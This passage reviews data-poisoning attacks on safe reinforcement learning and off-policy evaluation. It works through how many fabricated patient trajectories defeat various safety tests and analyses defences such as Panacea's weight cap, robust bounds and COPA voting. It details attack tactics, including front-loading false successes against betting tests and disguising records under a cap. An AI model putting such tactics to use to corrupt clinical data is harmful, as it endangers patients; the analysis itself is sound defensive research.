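A record with a single choice of settings can still have a large weight. Suppose πb's peak for CR is at 25 and πe's is at 6. For any CR of 6 or less, πe's density is 20 times πb's. If the peaks for CF are at 16 and 2, the ratio for any CF of 2 or less is 15, so a record with both settings in those ranges has a weight of 300. In the experiment, the attacker found the pair of CR and CF settings with the largest ratio and added k copies of a record with that pair, each with a perfect return of 1.

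Ozisik and Thomas chose one pair of policies for each problem and ran each policy 10,000 times to estimate its true performance. They then built datasets of 1,500 genuine trajectories, added as many as 150 fabricated ones, and averaged the Hoeffding bound over 750 trials.

| | J(πb) | J(πe) | False records needed, IS | False records needed, WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.797 | 0.728 | 49 | 1 |
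| Diabetes | 0.218 | 0.145 | 49 | 1 |

The change was abrupt. Below these numbers the test accepted the worse policy in about 0% of trials, and above them in about 100%.

The 49 false trajectories make up 3.2% of the enlarged file. Ozisik and Thomas compare this to a morning's data from a badly configured insulin pump, or to the hours when bad weather disables a self-driving car's sensors. I find the comparison weak. If each record covers a day, as in the earlier insulin experiments, 49 records from one patient would take seven weeks to collect. A badly configured pump would also hardly record 49 perfect days, each with the settings that carry the largest weight. Ozisik and Thomas do say that they meant the experiment to show fragility, not to establish how much false data it takes to break each method.

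### Why 49

It is odd that two such different problems should break at exactly the same number. The paper doesn't explain this, but a short calculation that is not in the paper does. Each false trajectory has a weighted return of i*, so together they add k × i* / (n + k) to the average. Hoeffding's bound subtracts i* × √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k)). If i* is very large, the genuine returns and J(πb) are negligible next to these two terms. Both terms are proportional to i*, which cancels, and the worse policy passes once

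k > √((n + k) × ln(1/δ) / 2)

With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 48.2, so 49 is the smallest whole number that works. The paper does not state δ for these runs, but it calls 0.05 and 0.01 typical. With δ = 0.01, the number would have been 60.

Here, "very large" means only that i* is above about 170, which gives 49 in both problems with the performances in the table above. In the grid, i* easily exceeds this, since the plotted bounds reach the order of 10²⁹.

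Under this rule, the number of false records needed to break the test grows only with the square root of the file's size. For case B, where i* is only 4, the same calculation includes the genuine returns and compares the average bound with 0.56.

| Genuine records | False records needed, very large i* | Share of file | False records needed, case B | Share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16 | 9.6% | 25 | 14% |
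| 1,500 | 49 | 3.2% | 110 | 6.8% |
| 15,000 | 151 | 1.0% | 702 | 4.5% |
| 150,000 | 475 | 0.3% | About 5,800 | 3.7% |

When the weights are very large, breaking the test in a file a hundred times as long takes only about ten times as many false records. If 1% of incoming records are false in the way that most damages the test, the test holds until the file reaches about 15,000 records. If 0.1% are, it holds until about 1.5 million. Collecting more data therefore makes failure more likely, as it does when the log contains a wrong probability.

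Small weights provide a floor. In case B the share can't fall below about 3.4%, however long the file, because the false records have to lift the average from 0.44 to 0.56 and none of them counts for more than 4. In general the floor is

(J(πb) − J(πe)) / (i* − J(πe))

so it is high when the candidate is much worse than the current policy and when the two policies behave alike. Ozisik and Thomas give similar advice from their formulas, suggesting that a practitioner with two candidates might prefer the one with the smaller α.

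### One record for weighted importance sampling

The ten-dose example shows why so few false records can break WIS. In a dataset of 1,500 genuine trajectories, the weights add up to about 1,500 on average. Adding one false trajectory with a weight of 1,048,576 and a return of 1 gives that trajectory more than 99.8% of the total weight, so the WIS estimate is above 0.998 whatever happened to the genuine patients. Because WIS estimates never exceed 1, Ozisik and Thomas use Hoeffding's bound with b = 1, which subtracts only 0.03. The resulting lower bound is about 0.97, higher than the expected return of almost any current policy.

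The same record also raises the IS estimate by about 700. But Hoeffding's bound for IS subtracts about 33,000 because the weights can be as large as a million, so the lower bound is still far below zero.

If the genuine records give an accurate WIS estimate, one false record is enough to break the test with a weight far below a million, about 880 in the grid experiment and about 210 in the diabetes experiment. In case B, where the largest weight is 4, a WIS test takes about 138 false records to break and an IS test about 110, so the order of the two tests is reversed.

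Ozisik and Thomas argue that neither the formulas for α nor the experiments show that one estimator is more robust than the other. The formulas seem to favour WIS, whose α is only slightly above 1 while that of IS can be enormous, and the experiments seem to favour IS, by 49 to 1. They point out that robustness also depends on how far apart the two policies really are and on how accurately the test estimates πe from clean data. WIS is more accurate, so its bound on the clean data was already close to J(πb), and a small increase was enough to break the test.

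With 1,500 trajectories and weights this large, the IS bound on clean data is so far below zero that the test would reject every candidate, even a perfect one. The test withstands the first 48 false records only because the bound starts so low. It would be useful to a hospital only for detecting tampering, since an approval would be a sign that the data had been altered.

### Tighter bounds and false records

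Ozisik and Thomas say that their analysis extends to other bounds, such as Bernstein's. They do not analyse Student's t-test, which the insulin experiment of 2019 used, or the betting tests developed since. The same kind of calculation gives a rough idea of how these would fare with 1,500 genuine records and δ = 0.05:

| Test | Case B, largest weight 4 | Very large weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding with IS | 110 | 49 |
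| Hoeffding with WIS | 138 | 1 |
| Student's t with IS | 77 | 3 |
| Betting with a 4% stake, false records first | 14 | 1 |

A single enormous value raises the t-test's standard error as much as the average, which protects the test against one or two false records. Three equally enormous values put the average about 1.73 standard errors above zero, which exceeds the test's threshold of 1.65. This ratio doesn't depend on the total number of records, so three false records would also defeat the test on a file of 150,000.

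The betting test is vulnerable because it can stop as soon as it reaches a passing result. In case B, each false high-dose success multiplies the gambler's money by about 1.25, so 14 in a row turn $1 into more than $20 before the test reaches a genuine record. Shuffling the file or fixing the stopping point in advance would remove most of this vulnerability in case B, but not in cases where a single record is enough to pass the test.

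The methods that use clean data most efficiently are therefore often the easiest to corrupt with false records. Hoeffding's bound is loose, which makes it inefficient with clean data but also lets it tolerate some false records. Panacea, the remedy proposed in the same paper, caps the importance weights instead.

### The reviewers' objections

The four NeurIPS reviews of *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* were favourable in the end, but they raised doubts about how much the result shows. Two reviewers found the scope narrow. One of them called Seldonian reinforcement learning a niche and had checked the citation counts of the earlier papers to confirm this. Ozisik and Thomas replied that the analysis applies wherever someone computes a confidence interval around an importance sampling estimate, and they added this point to the published introduction.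 Their reply is partly convincing, because off-policy evaluation is much more common than Seldonian algorithms and false records with large weights distort it in the same way. But the exact formulas cover only two estimators with one bound.

The reviewer who called the field a niche also objected that the attack was a stand-in for real data problems, and that nobody could tell how much worse it was. Ozisik and Thomas replied that they did not want to assume that errors in intensive care would be only minor. Their reply justifies considering large errors, but it doesn't establish how much worse the attack is than real data problems.

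In case B of the two-dose example, an attacker has to overwrite about 93 of 1,500 records. If clerks enter random low-dose patients as high-dose, the average bound reaches the requirement after about 164 mistakes, less than twice as many. Other accidents are harmless, such as swapping successes and failures at the same rate for both doses. With ten doses, the gap between accidents and attacks becomes very wide, because one mistyped dose multiplies a trajectory's weight by 16, while the attacker's trajectory has a weight of a million. The worst case is therefore a reasonable guide to accidents when there are few decisions and the weights are small, but a poor one for long treatments.

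Another reviewer found it odd that the study considered only attacks on the safety data and ignored attacks on how πe is chosen. Ozisik and Thomas agreed that the choice of πe matters, but argued that violations of the guarantee come mainly from the test. Corrupting only the data for candidate selection can make bad candidates more frequent, but a sound test will still accept each of them with probability at most δ.

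This is correct for the Seldonian inequality, but the inequality doesn't limit the share of harmful policies among those that pass the safety test. An attack on the search can raise that share, and such attacks are easy. *COPA* (2022) reviews attacks that change the rewards in a stored data set to make an algorithm learn a policy the attacker chooses. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which poisoning 1% of the data cut performance by 90%.

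A real attacker would probably also corrupt the data used for candidate selection. If one fifth of the data goes to candidate selection, an attacker who adds 62 false trajectories before the split gets about 49 into the safety data. The other 13 or so push the search towards policies that favour the false trajectory and also give it a larger weight. The published definition of α-security takes πe as given, so it does not cover this combined attack.

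The same reviewer also asked about methods without a safety test, which Ozisik and Thomas left to future work. The meta-review recommended acceptance and asked them to tell casual readers that a mathematical guarantee does not replace medical oversight, and the published version includes this statement.

### Later attacks on off-policy evaluation

*Data poisoning attacks on off-policy policy evaluation methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2022) studies a subtler attacker, who can't add trajectories but can slightly shift some of the recorded states. In this setting πb's action probabilities weren't logged, so the analyst estimates them from the data. Shifting the states distorts these estimates and therefore every importance weight. It also distorts the learned values in methods that learn the value of each state.

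Finding the best records to shift is intractable because it requires trying every subset. Lobo and colleagues approximate the solution with influence functions, which estimate how much the final answer would change if one record changed slightly. The attacker picks the records with the most influence and shifts each in the most damaging direction, within a limit that keeps the record from looking like an outlier.

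They tested the attack on five evaluation methods in simulations of cancer treatment, HIV treatment and three control problems. Corrupting 3% to 5% of the states produced errors of more than 340% in the estimated value for HIV and 100% for mountain car. Random shifts of the same size had no significant effect. This is some evidence that small random errors are far less dangerous than deliberately chosen ones, at least when they average out.

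Weighted importance sampling (WIS) and a variant that normalises the weights at each step were among the most resistant methods in this study, with errors below 1% in most problems. Per-decision importance sampling, which does not normalise the weights, was off by billions of percent in one problem, balancing a pole on a cart. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalising reduces the influence of any one record.

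This result differs from the 2020 one, in which one record was enough to defeat WIS, because the attackers had different powers and the 2022 data were more constrained. In 2020 the attacker could invent a trajectory with the largest possible weight. In 2022 the attacker could only slightly alter existing records, πb agreed with πe on at least 90% of decisions, and the analysts kept every estimated probability at or above 0.01. Normalisation helps when many records have similar weights, but not when one record outweighs the rest. Even in the 2022 study, WIS had an error of 100% for mountain car. That study measured errors in estimates without any confidence bound, so it does not show how often a safety test would have accepted a bad policy.

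More recent work again studies fabricated records, mostly for bandits, where each episode has a single decision. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) lets the attacker add false records with believable rewards but not change genuine ones. The attack still succeeds, and the number of false records it needs grows more slowly than the number of decisions, much as in the square-root rule. The learners in that study had no filters or audits, and whether the attack extends to reinforcement learning is still an open question. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies an attacker who reads a stored log and adds to it before anyone deploys the learner. It measures the size of an attack by the number of false records, as Ozisik and Thomas do with k.

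## Panacea, a safety test with capped weights

False trajectories do the most damage when they have very large importance weights, so an obvious repair is to limit the weights. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* proposes a safety test called Panacea that does this. The user specifies k, the largest number of false trajectories the data might contain, and α, the largest increase in the confidence lower bound that the user will tolerate from them. Panacea computes a cap, c, from these two numbers and reduces every importance weight above c to c. It can't tell false trajectories from genuine ones, so it applies the cap to all of them. It then computes the lower bound in the usual way.

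Panacea's cap depends on how much corruption the user expects and how much distortion the user will accept, unlike the cap that Thomas and colleagues used in 2015 to tighten their bound.

### Computing the cap

With Hoeffding's bound, the formulas for ordinary importance sampling (IS) and weighted importance sampling (WIS) are

d = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − √(ln(1/δ) / 2(n + k))

IS: c = α / (d + k / (n + k))

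WIS: c = imin × (α − d) / (k × (1 − α + d))

where n is the number of genuine trajectories, imin is the smallest possible weight, and d is the small reduction in the allowance for sampling error when the file gets longer. Ozisik and Thomas obtained both formulas by taking their earlier expressions for α, replacing the largest possible weight i* with c, and solving for c.

For example, suppose a file has 1,500 genuine trajectories and at most ten false ones, and the user chooses δ = 0.05 and α = 0.1. The IS formula gives

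c = 0.1 / (0.0001 + 0.0066) ≈ 14.9

Ten false trajectories with this weight and a perfect return add 10 × 14.9 / 1,510, or about 0.098, to the estimate. The longer file accounts for the remaining 0.002 of the 0.1 that the user allowed. In the ten-dose example, where a weight can reach about a million, the same ten records would raise an uncapped estimate by about 6,900.

The IS version accepts a worse policy with probability below δ if the user's k is large enough and the candidate has to reach J(πb) + α instead of J(πb). Capping can only lower a weighted return, so it doesn't help bad policies pass. The WIS version is only quasi-α-secure, which is a weaker property, because WIS itself has no exact guarantee. In both versions, the cap has no effect unless the user chooses an α small enough to bring c below i*.

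### An attacker who knows about the cap

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* asked what would happen if the attacker knew that the hospital used Panacea. The original attack would still be the best one, and the formula for c already assumes it. Ozisik's doctoral dissertation, *Concentration Inequalities in the Wild* (2021), proves that raising an added record's weight or return never reduces the lower bound. With Panacea this is still true up to the cap, and any weight beyond the cap has no effect.

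However, the cap makes the attack easier to hide. In the ten-dose example with c = 14.9, the attacker no longer has to invent patients who received ten high doses. A record with six high doses and four low ones is less conspicuous and does just as much damage, because its weight of 16 already exceeds the cap. An attacker would also benefit from knowing k, because the guarantee no longer applies once the file contains more than k false records.

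### The two attacks repeated

Ozisik and Thomas repeated their grid and diabetes attacks against Panacea. Each time, they gave Panacea the true number of false trajectories, so the cap became stricter as that number rose.

| Test | False records needed, diabetes | False records needed, grid |
|---|---|---|
| IS, no cap | 49 | 49 |
| IS, α = 5 | 49 | 50 |
| IS, α = 1 | 53 | 55 |
| IS, α = 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
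| IS, α = 0.1 | More than 150 | More than 150 |
| WIS, no cap | 1 | 1 |
| WIS, α = 1 | 1 | More than 150 |
| WIS, α = 0.5 | 65 | More than 150 |
| WIS, α = 0.01 | 65 | More than 150 |

(The conference poster that Ozisik and Thomas presented under the same title swaps the two IS results for α = 0.5. The dissertation agrees with the paper.)

The failures with IS don't contradict the guarantee, because the experiments compared the bound with J(πb), not J(πb) + α. In both problems, the true performances of the two policies differ by only about 0.07. An α of 0.5 allows false records to raise the bound by several times this difference, so they can make the worse policy appear better.

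They don't do so immediately, because Hoeffding's bound subtracts a large amount for sampling error. In the diabetes problem with α = 0.5 and 59 false records, the formula gives a cap of 13. The false records then add about 0.49 to the estimate and Hoeffding's bound subtracts about 0.40. The difference of 0.09 is just enough to lift the worse policy over the requirement. With α = 0.1, 150 false records add less than 0.1 and the bound subtracts 0.03, which leaves too little for the worse policy to meet the requirement.

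### Why the weighted version held out

With WIS, Panacea raises the number of false records needed in the diabetes problem from one to 65. The number is the same for α = 0.5 and α = 0.01, even though one setting permits fifty times as much distortion as the other. This follows from the formula for c. With k = 10 and α = 0.1, the cap c is about 1.1% of imin, the smallest weight any trajectory could have, so Panacea reduces every weight in the file to the same value. For any α up to 0.5, this happens even if k is only 1.

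When all the weights are equal, they cancel out of the WIS formula, and the estimate is the plain average of the logged returns. That average measures the performance of πb, the policy that produced the data, and contains no information about πe.

The results fit this explanation. In the diabetes problem, the genuine returns average about 0.218. Adding 65 perfect returns raises the average to about 0.250, and Hoeffding's bound subtracts 0.031, which leaves 0.219, just above the required 0.218. In the grid, πb already averages 0.797, so perfect returns raise the average much less. By the same calculation, breaking the test there would take about 250 false records, more than the 150 that Ozisik and Thomas tried. With α = 1, the cap for one false record is about 95,000 times imin. This is apparently high enough to let the false record dominate in the diabetes problem, but the grid's smallest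 possible weight is probably so close to zero that the cap still reduces nearly all the weights to the same value.

So at α = 0.5 or below, the WIS version resists false records because its decision doesn't depend on the candidate. On a clean file, it compares πb's average return, minus an allowance for error, with πb's performance, so it rejects almost every candidate, however good. After 65 false records in the diabetes problem, it would accept any candidate. The paper doesn't mention this, and its experiments could not reveal it because they tested only one inferior policy per problem.

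### Good policies that fail

The experiments have the same gap for the IS version. Ozisik and Thomas say that a lower cap makes the algorithm more likely to keep the current policy, but they never ran Panacea on a candidate better than πb, so a test that rejected every candidate would have done at least as well in their experiments.

The worked example suggests that the IS version would also reject many good policies. With c = 14.9, Hoeffding's bound subtracts 14.9 × 0.0315, or about 0.47. Even a perfect policy, with a return of 1 on every trajectory, would have an average bound of at most 0.53. The grid problem requires a bound of 0.797, or 0.897 with α added, so the perfect policy would fail in a typical file. In the diabetes problem, where J(πb) is 0.218, a new policy would need a true performance of at least 0.69 for its average bound to meet even the ordinary requirement.

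Capping the weights still made the test more robust and closer to being usable than the uncapped IS test, which would also have rejected a perfect policy in both experiments.

The cap also discards genuine evidence. In the ten-dose example, the patients who matter most to the candidate's performance have weights in the thousands or higher, and a cap of 14.9 removes almost all of that weight. Even if every patient succeeded, the capped weighted returns would average only 0.13. With 1,500 trajectories, no choice of α would raise the average bound above 0.01, so Panacea can't help a user evaluate a policy this different from the current one.

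### Choosing α

Ozisik and Thomas concede that choosing a meaningful α might be hard. They suggest using knowledge of the problem, especially of how much good and bad policies differ in performance. They also advise keeping α between 0 and 1 and below the α that the uncapped test would have. The actual upper limit is stricter, because the candidate has to reach J(πb) + α and no policy can perform better than 1. In the grid, this rules out any α above 0.203.

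A smaller α can give better protection and still let more good policies through. It lowers the cap on the weights, so Hoeffding's bound subtracts less.

Suppose the new policy changes treatment only slightly, giving the high dose 30% of the time instead of 20% over ten decisions. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a patient recovers only after receiving at least three high doses. J(πb) is then 0.32 and J(πe) is 0.62, so the new policy is much better. The table shows average results for a clean file with k = 10 and δ = 0.05. In the row without a cap, α is the rise that ten false records could cause.

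| α | Cap | Average after capping | Hoeffding subtracts | Lower bound | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (no cap) | – | 0.62 | 1.82 | −1.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 0.015 | 2.2 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.005 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Only α = 0.015 lets the better policy pass. With α = 0.1, the cap is so high that the bound subtracts too much, and with α = 0.005, the cap is so low that it removes most of the evidence. The example favours Panacea, because a gain of 30 percentage points from a small change in treatment would be exceptional. But it shows that the IS version can both accept a good policy and protect against ten false records, which the published experiments don't show.

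The best cap balances these two effects. Raising c by 1 adds to the average in proportion to the share of logged trajectories that are successes with weights above c. It also increases the subtraction and the requirement by a total of about 0.038. The effects therefore balance when about 4% of the logged trajectories are successes with weights above c.

A user could estimate this share from the candidate-selection data and fix α before using the safety data. False records in the candidate-selection data might lead to a poor choice of α, but they would not invalidate the guarantee, which holds for any α fixed in advance.

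The user also has to take k into account when choosing α. A user who expects only one false record and leaves α at 0.1 gets a cap of about 148, and Hoeffding's bound then subtracts 4.7. Expecting less corruption would make the test impossible to pass unless the user also lowered α.

### Choosing k

The guarantee depends on k being a true upper limit, which Panacea doesn't check. Ozisik and Thomas suggest taking k from known error rates. For example, if a hospital uses software to extract treatments from doctors' notes, someone may have measured how often it makes mistakes. One of the four reviewers doubted that this would work everywhere, because how realistic and tight the limit is could vary widely between applications.

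An error rate gives the expected number of errors, but the user needs a limit that the actual number will rarely exceed. At a 1% error rate, 1,500 records contain 15 errors on average and, if the errors are independent, more than 22 about 3% of the time. A user who sets the limit k to 22 has to add this 3% to δ, so a nominal 5% risk becomes 8%. Clustered errors, such as those from a sensor that was faulty for a week, require a larger margin. A published error rate is also no guide to what a deliberate attacker will do.

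A clinic could also audit the file. If it checked a random 360 of 1,510 records against the original charts and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the file contained at most ten false records. The remaining 5% again adds to δ. The audit requires a trustworthy original, which patient-reported readings often lack.

If k is too low, the protection weakens gradually. Suppose the user sets k = 10 but the file contains 30 false records. With c = 14.9, those 30 records can raise the bound by about 0.30 instead of the permitted 0.1, so the distortion grows roughly in proportion to the number of false records. In the diabetes problem with these settings, the worse policy would need about 70 false records to reach J(πb) + α. But this safety margin comes from the 0.47 that Hoeffding's bound subtracts, which also makes a perfect policy fail in the grid.

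If k is set too high, the guarantee still holds, but the cap is lower than it needs to be. In the example of the small policy change, raising k from 10 to 30 with α fixed at 0.015 lowers the cap from 2.2 to about 0.75, and the good policy no longer passes.

The reviewer who doubted that users could know k also praised Panacea as easy to implement, but no independent team appears to have reproduced the experiments or extended the method, though a small follow-up could easily have gone unnoticed. In 2022, Lobo and colleagues used data poisoning to attack other off-policy evaluation methods and concluded that the field still needed methods statistically robust to it. An obvious next experiment would be to run Panacea on candidate policies better than πb and count how many it accepts.

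## Other methods that tolerate a limited share of bad data

Panacea, which caps the importance weights, requires the user to specify k, the largest number of false records. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable despite bad data, usually uses a fraction instead. In its contamination model, which dates to the statistician Peter Huber's work in the 1960s, most records are genuine, but an unknown fraction ε may contain anything. In the mild version, each record has a probability ε of being false, while in the harsh version, an attacker reads the whole file before choosing which records to replace.

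### A bias that more data can't remove

Suppose a file lists 1,000 patients, 550 of them as successes, and up to 10% of the records may be false. If 100 of the successes are invented, then 450 of the 900 genuine patients recovered, and the true success rate is 50%. If 100 of the failures are invented, then 550 of the 900 recovered, and the true rate is 61%. The file is identical in both cases, so no calculation can tell them apart. A file of a million patients with the same proportions would leave the same gap of 11 percentage points.

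The gap can be much wider when the values are more spread out. Suppose 1% of patients have a weighted return of 100 and the rest have 0, so the true average is 1. An attacker who can falsify 1% of the records can replace every 100 with a 0. The file then contains only zeros, just as it would if the true average were 0. The standard deviation, σ, is about 10, so the gap of 1 between the two averages is about σ√ε.

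Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences*, prove that this is a general limit. If a method's intervals are valid for every distribution with a standard deviation of at most σ, for some distribution they will nearly always be at least σ√ε wide, however much data there is. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value only halves this minimum width. Knowing the largest possible value, b, can help, because false records then move the average by at most about b × ε. In the two-dose example, where b = 4, this limit is about 0.04 when ε = 1%.

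The same argument applies to learning a policy. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) constructs two environments such that no single policy does well in both, and shows that a learner with contaminated data can't distinguish them. The learner therefore incurs a loss proportional to ε even with infinite data.

### Robust averages

The oldest method is the trimmed mean. An analyst sorts the values, discards a fixed share at each end, and averages the rest. This removes a false value of a million, along with the largest genuine values.

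Unfortunately, the largest weighted returns are often the best evidence for a new policy. In case A of the two-dose example, where the candidate is better, 12% of records have a weighted return of 4, 32% have 0.25 and the rest have 0. Trimming 5% from each end leaves an average of

(0.07 × 4 + 0.32 × 0.25) / 0.90 = 0.40

The candidate's true performance is 0.56 and the requirement is 0.44, so a test based on this average would reject the better policy even with unlimited clean data.

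To compute a median of means, the analyst shuffles the records, splits them into equal groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the group averages. With 1,500 records in 50 groups of 30, ten false records can spoil at most ten groups. The other 40 averages are genuine, so the median stays within their range even if the false values are enormous. The method fails once half the groups are spoiled. Using more groups protects against more false records but makes each group smaller and its average noisier.

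Skewed data also make this method inaccurate. In the ten-dose example, almost every group of 30 would lack the rare patients on whom most of πe's performance depends, so the median would be far below the true value.

A safety test needs only a lower bound, so the user can trim only the largest weighted returns. If at most k records are false, the user deletes the k records with the largest weighted returns and averages the remaining n. These are the n smallest values in the file, so their average can't exceed that of the genuine records. Hoeffding's bound on the remaining records is therefore valid whatever the false records contain, and the candidate still only has to reach J(πb). The same reasoning justifies filling in missing returns with the worst case.

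In case A with k = 10, a clean file would need about 2,200 records for the average bound to pass, compared with 1,665 without protection. This trimming doesn't make Hoeffding's bound usable for long treatments, where it remains far too loose.

### A confidence bound that allows for contamination

Wang and Ramdas start from the betting bounds, where the gambler bets that the true average exceeds m and a single enormous false value can win the game at once. They prevent this with a function that levels off, so that no record can more than double the money or more than halve it. They also charge a fee for every record by dividing the money by

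1 + λ²σ²/2 + 1.5ε

where λ sets the size of the bet. The 1.5 is the difference between the largest factor, 2, and the smallest, 0.5. It covers the most that a false record can gain over a genuine one. With the fee, the game is fair or unfavourable whenever the true average is m or less, even if a fraction ε of the records are false. As with the ordinary bet, the user can check the result after every record.

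With a suitable λ and enough data, the resulting interval is very likely to be at most 28σ√ε wide, which is 28 times the unavoidable minimum. An interval that Wang and Ramdas derive from a trimmed mean by Lugosi and Mendelson is at least 136 times the minimum. The factor of 28 comes from the proof and isn't used to calculate the interval, which was much narrower in their simulations. In one simulation, where a ninth of the data came from a distribution with extreme values, the robust interval always contained the true average, but an ordinary one did not.

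The user has to supply both σ and ε. Without a limit on σ, no useful interval can be valid for every distribution. Wang and Ramdas don't know whether a limit on ε is also necessary.

In off-policy evaluation, σ can't exceed the square root of the average squared weight, which depends on the policies. In the two-dose example that average is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25, so σ is at most 1.8. With ten doses the average is 3.25¹⁰, and the limit on σ is about 360. If ε is 1%, the limit on σ√ε is then 36, which is useless for a success rate between 0 and 1. If the new policy gives the high dose only 30% of the time instead of 80%, the ten-dose limit on σ falls to about 1.35 and the limit on σ√ε to about 0.14. Robust bounds, like ordinary ones, therefore work only for modest changes of policy.

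### Putting the bound inside a safety test

Wang and Ramdas also give a simpler bet for values between 0 and 1. Each record, X, multiplies the money by

1 + λ(X − m) − ε|λ|

They compare the last term to an insurance cost. For a bet that the average is above m, this term has the same effect as raising m by ε. The weighted returns in the two-dose example reach 4, so they must be divided by 4 before the method can be applied. Allowing for ε = 1% then raises the requirement in case A from 0.44 to 0.48.

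| Test in case A | Records needed, no allowance | Records needed, allowing for 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, deleting the largest weighted returns | 1,665 | About 3,300 |
| Betting, with the best stake | About 575 | About 1,370 |

These figures are for files that turn out to be clean. Once the allowance exceeds about 3%, neither test can be expected to pass, however long the file. Because ε is fixed, a protected test may keep returning NSF no matter how much data is added. Without protection, bad data can more easily cause a false pass as the file grows.

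The two tests protect against different attackers. The betting proof assumes that each record is false with probability at most ε, given the earlier records. An attacker who places 14 false high-dose successes at the start of the file in case B breaks this assumption and would still get the worse policy accepted, because the insurance cost barely reduces each gain. Deleting the k largest weighted returns protects against this attack if k is at least 14.

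A complete safety test would also need correct action probabilities in the log and a justification for the limit on ε or k. If J(πb) is estimated from the same log, the upper bound on it needs its own allowance for false records.

No published Seldonian algorithm appears to combine these pieces, although each is available. *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes close because it computes a certified confidence interval from logged data, but it protects against an attacker who disturbs what the policy observes, not against false records in the log.

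### Learning a policy from corrupted data

A separate line of research builds the protection into the learning algorithm. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let an attacker inspect a dataset of single steps (state, action, reward and next state) and replace a fraction ε of them. They ask how much worse the learned policy must be than the best one.

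Zhang and colleagues prove that the unavoidable loss is proportional to d × H × ε, where H is the number of decisions and d is the number of features that describe a state and action. In a simple table, d is the number of state-action pairs. The factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate on the pair with the fewest records. With 100 pairs and records spread evenly among them, each pair has 1% of the records, so an attacker who controls 0.1% of the file can falsify a tenth of one pair's records. With 1,000 pairs, the same attacker can falsify all of one pair's records. This is true even if the attacker changes only rewards. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the factor d also applies to evaluating a fixed policy, which is what a safety test has to do.

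Their algorithm works backwards from the last decision and estimates the value of each action by a regression that resists outliers. If the data cover every feature well, the loss satisfies

loss ≤ c₁ × [sampling error + (σ + H) × H² × ε / ξ]

Here σ is the noise in the rewards, and ξ measures how well the data cover the least-covered feature. Adding records shrinks the sampling error but not the other term, which is proportional to ε, the share of false records.

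Real files rarely cover everything. With partial coverage, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the value of poorly covered actions, and the term that remains becomes

[(σ + H) × H + H² × √d] × √(d × κ × ε)

where κ measures how poorly the data cover the policy used for comparison. This term grows with √ε, so halving the loss requires a quarter as many false records. The penalty also depends on ε, so the user has to know it.

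Zhang and colleagues use an example with two actions to show why this knowledge is necessary. In medical terms, suppose 10% of patients in a very large dataset received a new drug and are all recorded as successes, while the old drug worked half the time. If the data are clean, the new drug always works, but if 10% of the records are false, all of those successes may have been failures, in which case the new drug never works. An algorithm that learns the best policy from clean data has to choose the new drug, and it loses half of the possible return if the drug never works. A learner that could still try both drugs would soon discover the error, but one limited to a fixed dataset can't.

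Later work has extended the theory more than it has improved the rate. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) reviews an extension to general environments by Ye and colleagues, who weight records by their uncertainty. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers policies that change their own environment and assumes that the attacker can falsify rewards and next states but not the recorded states and actions. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) again proves a loss that grows with √ε under partial coverage and notes the same rate for single learners and two-player games.

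These results could in principle protect a current policy, because Zhang and colleagues allow any policy as the comparison. If the comparison policy is πb, κ is 1 and the theorem limits how much worse than πb the new policy can be. But a safety test needs a number to compare with J(πb), and the theorem doesn't give one, because the factor c₁ stands for unspecified constants and logarithms, the partial-coverage bound omits similar ones, and the sampling error contains an unspecified power of d.

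With ten decisions, 100 state-action pairs, noiseless rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 1%, the partial-coverage term is 1,100 even if every hidden constant is set to 1. The largest possible total reward is only 10. The theorems show which quantities matter and how fast the damage grows, but a hospital can't use them to decide whether to switch policies.

### Voting among separately trained policies

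*COPA* takes a more direct approach by limiting how many parts of the algorithm one false record can reach:

1. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 parts. The assignment depends only on the trajectory's own contents, so adding a record doesn't move any others.
2. The algorithm trains a separate policy, called a sub-policy, on each part.
3. In each state, the sub-policies vote, and the action with the most votes wins.

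Adding or deleting one trajectory changes one part and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 35 sub-policies vote for the low dose and 15 for the high dose. Each vote that switches from low to high cuts the lead of 20 by two, so ten switches produce a 25 to 25 tie, which a fixed rule decides. If the rule favours the low dose, the decision survives ten added or deleted trajectories, but an eleventh could reverse it. If the rule favours the high dose, the decision survives only nine.

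Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because deleting the old one may affect one part and adding the new one may affect another. A tolerance of ten changes therefore covers only five replaced trajectories. The calculation works even if the file is corrupted. If the file gives a 35 to 15 vote and differs from the genuine data by no more than the tolerated number of changes, the genuine data would have led to the same decision.

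The limit is on the number of changed records, so the tolerated share shrinks as the dataset grows. Even a unanimous vote of 50 sub-policies tolerates at most 25 changes, which is 1.7% of a dataset of 1,500 trajectories and 0.017% of one with 150,000. Splitting the data into more parts raises the limit but leaves each sub-policy with less data.

A close vote can be fragile even if the policies agreed a moment earlier, so *COPA* also offers a vote over several recent states. In its example, six sub-policies split three to three in the current state, and one changed record can reverse the decision. Over the last seven states the votes are 36 to 6, and the decision survives two changed records. Voting over several states helped in Freeway, a video game in which the right action seldom changes from one moment to the next. It usually made results worse in Breakout, where the right action changes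 quickly, and in a driving simulator.

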